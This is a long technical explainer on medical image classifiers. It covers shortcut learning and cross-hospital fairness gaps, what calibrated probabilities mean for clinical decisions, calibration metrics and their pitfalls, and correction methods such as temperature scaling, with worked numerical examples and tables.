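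Some training methods could close the gaps. One of them, DANN, adds a second output trained to predict the patient's group, and adjusts the features so that this prediction fails. In Boston, such methods removed most of the age gap in detecting enlarged hearts, with little loss of AUC. However, on the "no findings" task, the networks with smaller error gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups.

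The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang's team tested the networks on five other collections, with 16 combinations of task and patient group. In five combinations, networks with smaller gaps in Boston had larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the gaps were only weakly related. A network trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the rate at which it wrongly cleared ill patients was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than at Stanford.

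Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻⁹³ for this difference, but 42 overlapping comparisons can't support nearly that much certainty. The p-values are probably so small because the analysis treated 1,000 resamples of the same results as independent data. The finding is plausible, but another research team should try to replicate it.

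Later work has not resolved the problem. *Stride-Net* (2026) describes fairness methods for chest X-rays as still inconsistent across datasets, and notes that some achieve equality by making results worse for everyone. The six image-text models that Sourget and colleagues tested for drains also had clear performance gaps between age groups, and smaller ones by sex and race. The results for Asian patients and for those aged 18–25 varied widely because few of them had each disease, which makes these small groups hard to judge.

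### Which remedies work?

The best-supported remedy is to break the link between the shortcut and the label in the training data. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, giving both hospitals the same pneumonia rate removed the gap between the internal and external scores. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, two of the COVID-19 researchers recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. They also found that better data helped much more than a different architecture. Careful data collection seems to help too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested only image sharpness and contrast as shortcuts, and found that they revealed the label in COVIDx, a popular set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals.

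Cropping can remove a shortcut that lies outside the crop, such as ink beside a mole, but not a difference that runs through the whole image. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks still learned differences between sources after the researchers cropped COVID-19 X-rays to the lungs.

Developers can also train a network to ignore a known shortcut, as DANN does with patient groups. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) applied this idea to the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the patient, front to back or back to front, and improved results at an external hospital. In *MIMM-X* (2025), Fay, Reguigui and colleagues extended the approach to several shortcuts at once and reported success on three datasets of MRI scans and X-rays. But developers need to know which feature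 to suppress. These methods also fail if all positive cases come from one source and all negatives from another, because removing every trace of the source would also remove the signs of disease.

Finding unknown shortcuts is harder. Most audits compare groups listed in patient records, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these miss failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped test images with similar features and compared the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so a reviewer could have found the problem without knowing about drains in advance. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the subgroups a radiologist had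 already identified.

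## What does a calibrated probability mean, and why do clinicians need one?

Nobody can check a stated probability on a single patient, who either has the disease or doesn't. Calibration is therefore defined over many patients, and the stated probability has to match the observed frequency at every score. With X for the image, Y for the true state (1 if diseased, 0 if healthy) and p(X) for the stated probability, the definition is

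P(Y = 1 | p(X) = q) = q for every score q

In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Suppose a network screens 1,000 people for referable diabetic retinopathy and gives each of them one of three scores.

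| Stated probability | People | With the disease | Stated probability, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 1% |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | 4% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20% |

The original scores are perfectly calibrated, and their AUC is 82% (counting ties as half). Halving them doesn't change the AUC. Accuracy at a threshold of 50% also stays at 93%, because no score reaches the threshold in either case and 930 of the 1,000 people are healthy. But the halved scores add up to only 35 expected cases of disease, and there are 70.

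A classifier can also be calibrated without being able to tell ill people from healthy ones. A program that gave everyone a probability of 7% would be perfectly calibrated here, since 70 of the 1,000 people are ill, but its AUC would be 50%. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), guidance from 73 experts on measuring the performance of image analysis, uses a similar example to correct the common misconception that a calibrated score is the patient's own true risk. The same person might get 40% from the network and 7% from the program, and both would be calibrated.

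Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, therefore distinguish four levels:

- Mean calibration: the average stated probability equals the prevalence.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the probabilities are on average neither too extreme nor too close together.
- Moderate calibration: the stated probability equals the observed frequency at every score, as in the definition above.
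- Strong calibration: the two agree for every possible combination of inputs.

They call the last level utopian. For images it would be impossible to verify, because no two patients have the same image.

In real networks, too, a more accurate model can give less reliable probabilities. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4% for ConvNeXt, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. Many studies would miss this difference because calibration is the measure that machine learning studies most often omit, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

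### The top class or the disease?

Papers on neural networks often test a different property, confidence calibration, which involves only the score of the highest-scoring class. This score is called the network's confidence. A network is confidence-calibrated if, for example, 80% of the classifications it makes with 80% confidence are correct, counted across all classes together.

Confidence calibration can hide large errors. In an example by Gupta and Ramdas, a network diagnoses half of the patients with disease A and the other half with disease B, each with 60% confidence. But only 20% of the first group have disease A, while everyone in the second group has disease B. On average, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so the network is perfectly confidence-calibrated, but 60% is the wrong probability for every patient. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this problem in a ResNet-50 that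 they tested on everyday images in ten classes. When its confidence was between 50% and 60%, its overall accuracy matched, but it was right about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% when it chose another.

The different definitions of calibration can disagree even when there are only two classes if confidence is pooled across the classes, although Maier-Hein and colleagues describe them as equivalent in the two-class case. Suppose 100 patients get a disease probability of 90% and 80 of them are ill, while another 100 get a probability of 10% and none of them are ill. The network's confidence in its predicted class is 90% for all 200 patients, and it is right for 180 of them, or 90%, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated even though every disease probability is 10 percentage points too high.

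A clinician needs the probability of the disease that the decision is about. If a network classifies a skin lesion as benign with 80% confidence, the remaining 20% could belong to melanoma or to something harmless. Class-wise calibration applies the two-class definition to each disease separately. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend measuring it when some classes matter more than others, and recommend top-class calibration only in rare cases. Canonical calibration is the strictest option because it requires all the probabilities to be right together. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes it as notoriously difficult to estimate and possibly stricter than practice requires.

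### From harms and benefits to a threshold

The probability matters because it determines whether to act. Let b be the benefit of treating a sick patient and h the harm of treating a healthy one, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × b and an expected harm of (1 − p) × h. Treatment is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (h + b)

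If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A doctor who uses this threshold accepts up to 19 needless treatments for each patient who benefits. The same reasoning applies to referrals and biopsies.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors can use this probability to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor. In discussions with clinicians from several countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%.

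Developers often instead choose the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. It also implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, which nothing about the treatment justifies.

Miscalibration does the most damage when a patient's true risk is near the treatment threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, so treating one patient with the disease does as much good as treating 19 patients without it does harm. Let h be the harm of treating one patient without the disease. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 8%, treating them all would help eight and harm 92, a net gain of 8 × 19h − 92h = 60h. If the network halves their probability to 4%, they go untreated and lose this gain. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 3%, a network that doubles their probability to 6% gets them treated,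 which causes a net harm of 40h (3 × 19h − 97h = −40h). Patients with a true risk of 40% would be treated even if the network reported 20%.

Such errors can affect many people. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a British study that compared two models for predicting ten-year cardiovascular disease risk in two million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 77.1%. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 77.6%, but overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 206 for NICE Framingham.

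### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a classifier's decisions do at a given threshold t. Among n patients, treatment brings a total gain of TP × b − FP × h. Dividing by n × b gives the gain per patient, in units of one correctly treated patient. Since h/b equals t/(1 − t) at the threshold derived above, the result is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The classifier's net benefit is meaningful only when compared with that of two simple policies. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody can have a positive net benefit, sometimes higher than the classifier's.

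The table shows the net benefit for the 1,000 people in the screening example at a threshold of 5%, where each false positive counts 1/19 as much as a true positive.

| Stated probabilities | People referred | Ill | Healthy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 2%, 8%, 40% | 300 | 56 | 244 | 0.043 |
| Halved: 1%, 4%, 20% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.037 |
| Inflated: 6%, 20%, 70% | 1,000 | 70 | 930 | 0.021 |
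| Divided by ten: 0.2%, 0.8%, 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AUC is 82% in every row. Per 1,000 people screened, halving the scores misses 16 more ill people and spares 184 healthy people a referral. If missing one ill person is as bad as referring 19 healthy people, those 184 avoided referrals offset about 9.7 missed cases, so the net loss is equivalent to 6.3 detected cases. With the inflated scores, the clinic refers everyone to a specialist, so the network contributes nothing. Dividing the scores by ten makes the network harmful, because the clinic would do better to refer everyone.

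In the ADNEX study, 894 women had surgery and 434 of them had a malignant tumor. At a threshold of 10%, the model correctly flagged 414 of these and wrongly flagged 164 women with benign tumors. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving everybody advanced surgery. Although the model's AUC was 91%, its advantage at this threshold was equivalent to only about 1.4 more correctly treated women per 100. Because people disagree about the right threshold, Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, which they call decision curve analysis. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everybody or for nobody at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

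### Measures of calibration

The most informative tool for checking calibration is a reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot. Researchers sort cases with similar predicted probabilities into bins, then plot the observed frequency of disease in each bin against the average predicted probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the predicted probabilities are too high. Researchers can also fit a smooth curve instead of using bins.

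ECE reduces the diagram to a single number. It is usually computed from the confidence in the top class:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m. Suppose a network classifies 60 images with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and classifies 40 images with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. Then ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. Replacing confidence with the disease probability, and accuracy with the frequency of the disease, gives the class-wise version.

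The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because they compare each probability p with the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Log loss is the same loss that fine-tuning usually minimizes. For a patient with a stated probability of 20%, the Brier score is 0.64 if the patient is ill and 0.04 if not. Lower is better on both measures, and both are "proper", meaning that on average no other probability scores better than the true one. This is easy to show for the Brier score. If the true risk is q, the expected score is

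q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only if p equals q. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the probability is right.

The calibration intercept and slope describe the direction of the error. Statisticians estimate them by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the stated probability, ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(actual risk) = intercept + slope × logit(stated probability)

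To get the intercept, they fix the slope at 1, so that the intercept measures only whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative one means that the probabilities are too high. They then fit the slope freely. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, a stated probability of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 75%, and a stated probability of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 25%.

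In the 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, which means its probabilities were too high and too extreme. The ADNEX model had a good slope (0.93), but its intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more malignant tumors than it predicted.

Applied to the screening example, the measures give these values:

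| Measure | Calibrated scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 82% |
| ECE of the disease probability | 0% | 3.5% |
| Brier score | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Log loss | 0.192 | 0.208 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.8 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.1 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.043 | 0.037 |

### How the measures mislead

Every probability in the right-hand column is half of what it should be, yet the ECE is only 3.5%. When a disease is rare, most probabilities are small, and so are the gaps in percentage points. The Brier score has the same weakness. A model that always predicts the prevalence has a Brier score of 0.25 when half of the patients are ill, but 0.09 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.01 at 1%, so a low score may only show that the disease is rare. The score also doesn't take the referral threshold into account. When the probabilities are halved, more than 90% of the increase in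 the score comes from the 100 people at 40%, whose referral doesn't change. The 200 people who lose their referral account for most of the rest.

Log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score to missed cases of a rare disease. If the predicted probability of disease for an ill patient falls from 1% to 0.1%, the Brier score for that case rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. However, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) finds log loss unstable when there are outliers or wrong labels. If the network gives a healthy image a one-in-a-million probability of disease and the image is mislabeled as diseased, it adds 13.8 to the total log loss, about as much as 20 predictions of 50%.

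ECE also depends on how the images are divided into bins. Suppose the network in the hand-worked example had been right on 85% of the 40 images with 70% confidence. Its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 12%. With all 100 images in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 85%, so the ECE would be zero. The network is underconfident on those 40 images and overconfident on the other 60, and these errors cancel when the images share a bin. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn developers never to use the final test data to choose the number of bins.

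More bins create a different problem because each contains fewer cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network is about 80% confident on each of 100 test images, and a researcher divides the images into ten bins of ten. The accuracy in a bin will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average by chance, so the ECE will be about 10%. With 10,000 images in ten bins, it would be about 1%. Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of images, so even the entire BUSI collection of 780 ultrasound images would put only 52 in each. They also calculated the Brier score and log loss, which supported their main findings.

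The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues suggests using at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it to get a precise calibration curve. At a prevalence of 2%, that takes about 10,000 patients. With less data, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope, but good values for both don't guarantee that the curve is close to the diagonal. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a popular significance test for calibration, because its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error. A poorly calibrated model can also pass the test in a small study because there is too little data to detect the error.

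The Brier score avoids the binning problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it also uses all the probabilities instead of only the top one. But it combines calibration with discrimination, so a network can improve its score by ranking patients better while its probabilities get less reliable. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest reporting its square root as an upper limit on the calibration error. This limit is safe but can be very loose. It is 23 percentage points for the perfectly calibrated scores in the screening example.

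Finally, a network can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a subgroup. Suppose it gives 500 men and 500 women a 6% probability of disease, and 10% of the men and 2% of the women have it. Overall, 6% have the disease, so every measure that pools the patients shows perfect calibration. With a referral threshold of 5%, all the women are referred even though their group's risk is only 2%. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration plots for subgroups, and they drew such plots for women before and after menopause. Each subgroup needs enough cases, which small image collections rarely provide.

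### When a score doesn't need to be calibrated

Some uses depend only on how the scores rank patients. A radiology department may use a network to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first, or a clinic with 100 free appointments may invite the 100 people with the highest scores. Halving every score would not change the ranking, so AUC is more relevant than calibration for these uses.

A hospital can also compensate for miscalibration by choosing its own threshold. In the screening example, the halved scores with a threshold of 2.5% lead to the same referrals as the original scores with a threshold of 5%. One way to choose a threshold is to weight each kind of error by its harm and pick the threshold with the least total harm on local data. For ADNEX, if a missed cancer is nine times as harmful as a needless operation, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but the threshold with the least total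 harm in the study was 6%, as one would expect from a model whose probabilities are too low.

This is a sound solution for a single yes-or-no decision at one hospital, as long as there are enough local cases with known outcomes and the patients and equipment don't change. In effect, it calibrates the score at a single point. The threshold may not suit another hospital. For example, the threshold that Moffett and colleagues chose at Duke wrongly flagged more than half of the benign breast masses at Emory.

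Anyone who has to interpret a predicted probability needs it to be calibrated. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues gives the example of couples considering IVF, who would get false hope from an inflated chance of a live birth, however well the model ranks them. Doctors and patients also weigh harms differently. If one patient would accept surgery at a 5% risk of cancer and another only at 40%, no single cutoff suits both, but each can compare a calibrated probability with their own threshold.

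## How well calibrated are fine-tuned CNNs, and what corrects them?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was no longer true of the CNNs in common use. LeNet, a small CNN from 1998, had an ECE of 4.9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer ResNet made fewer errors, but its ECE was 16.5%. It was overconfident, meaning its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

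### Why training produces overconfidence

If a two-class network gives an image the logits 4 and 0, the softmax turns them into 98% confidence in the first class. If that class is correct, the log loss is 0.018. Doubling the logits to 8 and 0 cuts the loss to 0.0003. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can therefore keep lowering its training loss just by making its logits larger. A large network with only a few hundred training images easily learns to classify them all correctly.

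On new images, some of these confident predictions are wrong, and the loss for each wrong one rises from 4 to 8. If 90% of the predictions are right, the average loss rises from 0.42 to 0.80, while accuracy stays the same.

In a ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, log loss on test images got worse late in training while the error rate was still falling, from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have given better probabilities but more mistakes. Guo and colleagues also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalization (which rescales the outputs of each layer during training) and in networks with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They don't claim these associations are causal.

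*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. By 2025, some of the most accurate ImageNet networks were underconfident. Developers therefore have to measure whether a network is overconfident or underconfident before they correct it.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

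pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

With T = 2, the logits 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. With T = 0.5, it would rise to 99.97%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. With two classes, the ranking of patients by predicted probability doesn't change either, but with three or more, the ranking for a single disease can change slightly because each probability also depends on how the other logits are spread out.

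To find T, the developer runs the finished network on held-out images and, without changing its weights, picks the temperature with the lowest log loss. Suppose 100 held-out images all have logits 4 apart, and 88 of the predictions are right. The average loss is 0.50 at T = 1 and 0.37 at T = 2, which is almost exactly the best temperature. Training images would give the wrong temperature because the network gets nearly all of them right, which makes even extreme confidence look justified.

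The table shows ECEs from Guo and colleagues. The bird and car networks are the most relevant here because they were fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, on about 6,000 and 8,000 photographs respectively.

| Network and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic regression | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 21.1% |
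| ResNet-50, 196 car models | 4.3% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.5% |

### Corrections with more parameters

Temperature scaling can only move two-class probabilities toward or away from 50%. A single temperature can't correct the halved scores in the screening example, where people with true risks of 2%, 8% and 40% got scores of 1%, 4% and 20%, because the lowest score needs a temperature of 1.2 and the highest needs 3.4.

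Platt scaling replaces the logit z with az + b and fits a and b to held-out outcomes. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. With a = 1.1 and b = 1.1, the halved scores become 1.9%, 8.3% and 39.5%.

The constant matters in medicine because developers often give rare classes extra weight in the loss. If 2% of lesions are melanomas and each counts 49 times as much as a harmless lesion, training pushes the score of a lesion with a true risk of 2% toward 50%. Temperature scaling can't correct this, but subtracting 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 49) from the logit does.

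For several classes, vector scaling fits a multiplier and a constant for each class, and matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the original logits. With seven kinds of skin lesion, vector scaling needs 14 parameters and matrix scaling needs 56. With 200 bird species, matrix scaling needs 40,200, and Guo and colleagues had only 2,897 images to fit them, which explains its 21.1% calibration error in the table.

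Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It finds the never-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases. Suppose ten images, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes healthy, healthy, ill, healthy, healthy, ill, ill, healthy, ill, ill. The method merges neighboring blocks of images whenever the lower-scoring block has a larger share of ill patients. This leaves four distinct probabilities: 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

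This method can correct errors of almost any shape, such as scores that are too high in the middle and too low at both ends. But a new patient who scores as high as the top two images gets a probability of 100% based on only two people. Everyone in a block gets the same probability, so the ranking within each block is lost.

### Changing the training loss

Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with something slightly lower. With C classes and strength λ, the new targets are

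(1 − λ) × old target + λ/C

With two classes and λ = 0.05, the targets are 97.5% and 2.5%. The loss is now lowest when the logits are 3.7 apart, and a larger gap increases it.

Entropy regularization subtracts α times the entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, from the loss. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly, so this favors less confident predictions. At the common setting of α = 0.1 the effect is mild, because the loss on a correctly classified image keeps falling until the logits are about 10 apart.

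Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. With γ = 3, an image whose correct class gets 90% contributes a thousandth of its usual loss, so training concentrates on images the network still gets wrong. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports lower ECEs than with ordinary log loss or label smoothing. However, focal loss isn't a proper score. If 90% of the patients with similar images are ill, log loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 90%, but focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 65%. This underconfidence can offset a network's overconfidence, but it may correct too little or too much.

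*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a more targeted method from Liang and colleagues. They added a penalty that applies when the training loss falls without a matching gain in accuracy, which is the pattern Guo's team had found.

Temperature scaling makes most of these training methods unnecessary. Roschewitz and colleagues compared training losses on eight image tasks, four of them medical, and found no consistent difference between the losses once they had corrected the networks after training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* advises training without label smoothing and then fitting a temperature. Training methods also transfer to medicine less reliably than temperature scaling does. In *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (2022), a form of label smoothing that varies by class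 greatly improved calibration on everyday images but worsened both calibration and discrimination for lung cancer on CT. Temperature scaling generally helped on both types of image.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. If three networks give an image 99%, 95% and 40%, the average is 78%, so their disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks and found them better calibrated than single networks.

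Averaging can also make an ensemble underconfident, even when each member is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and two calibrated networks each give a patient a 90% probability of being ill. If their evidence is independent, the true probability is 98.8%, because the odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, but the average is still 90%. The error is smaller for real networks because they share much of their evidence.

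One solution is to average the networks' outputs first and then fit one temperature to the average. On images from the training source, Roschewitz and colleagues got lower ECEs this way than by fitting a temperature to each network separately, but they got higher ECEs on images from other sources.

Giving each network its own temperature can change the diagnosis. If one network gives 98% for disease and another gives 8%, the average is 53%. If the first network needs a temperature of 4, its 98% becomes 73% and the average falls to 40%.

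### How many held-out images does a correction need?

Many medical collections have only a few hundred images, and every image set aside for calibration can't be used for training. *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon* (2020) divides the 780 breast ultrasound images of BUSI into 546 for training, 78 for validation and 156 for testing. In the temperature example above, 88% of the predictions were right and the best temperature was 2. Accuracy on a sample of 78 such images could easily be between 81% and 95%, which would put the fitted temperature between 1.3 and 2.8. With 1,000 images, the fitted temperature would be between 1.8 and 2.2.

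The figures below are rough guides based on standard errors. In isotonic regression, for example, a step with 100 images and a true frequency of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so ten steps with that precision require 1,000 images.

| Correction | What the held-out images determine | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A few hundred; under 100 gives only a rough value |
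| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Somewhat more, with enough ill and healthy patients |
| Vector scaling | Two numbers per class | Dozens or more of the rarest class |
| Isotonic regression | The height and position of every step | 1,000 or more |
| Label smoothing, entropy regularization, focal loss | Nothing, if the developer uses a standard strength | None |
| Ensemble | Nothing | None |

*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes the property in the last column as an advantage of training-time methods when data are scarce, although temperature scaling calibrated the paper's networks about equally well.

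A developer with 500 images can also use cross-validation. They train five networks, each on 400 of the images, and collect each network's logits for the 100 images it did not see. They then fit one temperature to the logits for all 500 images. The final network trains on all 500 and may be slightly more or less confident than the other five, so the temperature is approximate. The developer still needs separate test images to check whether the correction worked.

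### Four architectures on four medical collections

In one of the most direct tests of fine-tuned medical networks, Hekler and colleagues used the two-stage recipe to fine-tune two CNNs (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and BEiT), all pretrained on ImageNet. They chose the learning rates and other settings by cross-validation on the training images, which kept the validation images free for fitting corrections.

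| Collection | Training | Fitting corrections | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 78 | 156 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 4,708 | 524 | 624 |
| Skin lesions | 7,007 | 1,003 | 2,005 |
| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | 97,477 | 10,832 | 1,000 |

(The X-rays add up to 5,856, the total in *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025). The 5,586 that Hekler's team gives is apparently a misprint.)

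The CNNs were better calibrated and more accurate than the transformers on all four collections. The paper charts the medical ECEs without giving exact values. The breast result is weak evidence on its own, because with 156 test images in 15 bins, chance alone can produce an ECE of several percentage points. The agreement across four collections is more convincing. Hekler's team suggests that convolutions suit medical images because they focus on local patterns at several scales, but did not test this.

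On ImageNet, by contrast, the newer networks were underconfident, and ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT but less well calibrated. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, below the 2.1% that ViT reached, so rescaling its logits corrected most of its calibration error. On the medical collections, the more accurate networks were also better calibrated. A developer therefore can't choose a medical network by its calibration on ImageNet.

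Among the corrections, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves (splines) beat temperature scaling on ImageNet, but the most reliable methods on the medical images were temperature scaling and a variant that mixes the corrected probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. Corrections helped about as much for skin lesions as for everyday photographs, but less for the other three collections.

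A shortage of held-out images could explain this for breast ultrasound, but not for the retinal scans, which had 10,832. The retinal held-out images came from the source's training set and the test images from a separate set, so the two may differ in ways that a correction fitted to the held-out images can't account for.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, some of which reused the predictions of Hekler's networks. It ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score. Platt scaling came first on two-class image tasks, where eight of the 13 experiments used the breast and pneumonia networks. On average, it beat more than 80% of the other methods, while uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20%. For tasks with more than two classes, the best methods were vector scaling and forms of vector and matrix scaling with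 penalties against overfitting. Simple formulas therefore performed well, but a single temperature isn't always enough.

Berta and colleagues also explain why studies disagree about methods that sort scores into bins. These methods score well on ECE, which itself uses bins, but often worsen the Brier score because they discard differences between patients in the same bin.

A correction can also make calibration worse. Hekler's team fitted temperatures on clean ImageNet photographs, then added blur, noise and other synthetic corruptions. For EVA, another new transformer, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest severity and 3.4 at the highest. This is probably because EVA was underconfident on clean photographs, so temperature scaling raised its confidence, and the corruptions then lowered its accuracy.

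The team also corrupted the skin lesion images, for example by adding black corners and printed characters. ECE rose along with the error rate in all four networks, and ConvNeXt kept the lowest ECE. The evidence that corrections can worsen calibration comes from everyday photographs, not these images.

### Frozen encoders for diabetic retinopathy

Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, found the opposite ranking of architectures. They compared the CNN EfficientNet-B0 with two transformers: Google's MedSigLIP, trained on medical images paired with text, and RETFound, trained on 1.6 million unlabeled retinal images. They froze all three encoders and trained a small classifier on top of each to detect referable diabetic retinopathy. Training and internal tests used the 3,662 APTOS photographs from India, and the external test used 1,744 photographs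 from France.

| Encoder | Internal AUC | Internal ECE, before | Internal ECE, after | External AUC | External ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 91.5% | 10.9% |
| RETFound | 98.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 69.7% | 8.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 74.5% | 14.9% |

"Before" and "after" refer to temperature scaling, which had little to correct on the internal data. Freezing the encoder, stopping training early and averaging five classifiers probably all limited overconfidence, though the study didn't separate their effects. The average fitted temperatures were 1.11, 1.02 and 1.28. Each fit used about 440 images, and the temperatures varied between the five folds with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, so it was unclear whether RETFound's confidence needed to be raised or lowered.

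On the French photographs, the same temperatures changed the ECE by at most 1.4 points. RETFound had the lowest ECE (8.6%), but many of its scores were close to 50%. Its predictions at that confidence were right about half the time, so the scores were fairly well calibrated but not very useful. Its Brier score (0.185) was much worse than MedSigLIP's (0.127).

The two studies disagree on whether CNNs or transformers are better calibrated, but the disagreement is small. EfficientNet-B0's ECE was 0.8 points higher than MedSigLIP's, and the ECEs varied between folds by almost as much. EfficientNet-B0's Brier score was significantly worse (0.052 against 0.044), but that measure also depends on how well a network ranks patients.

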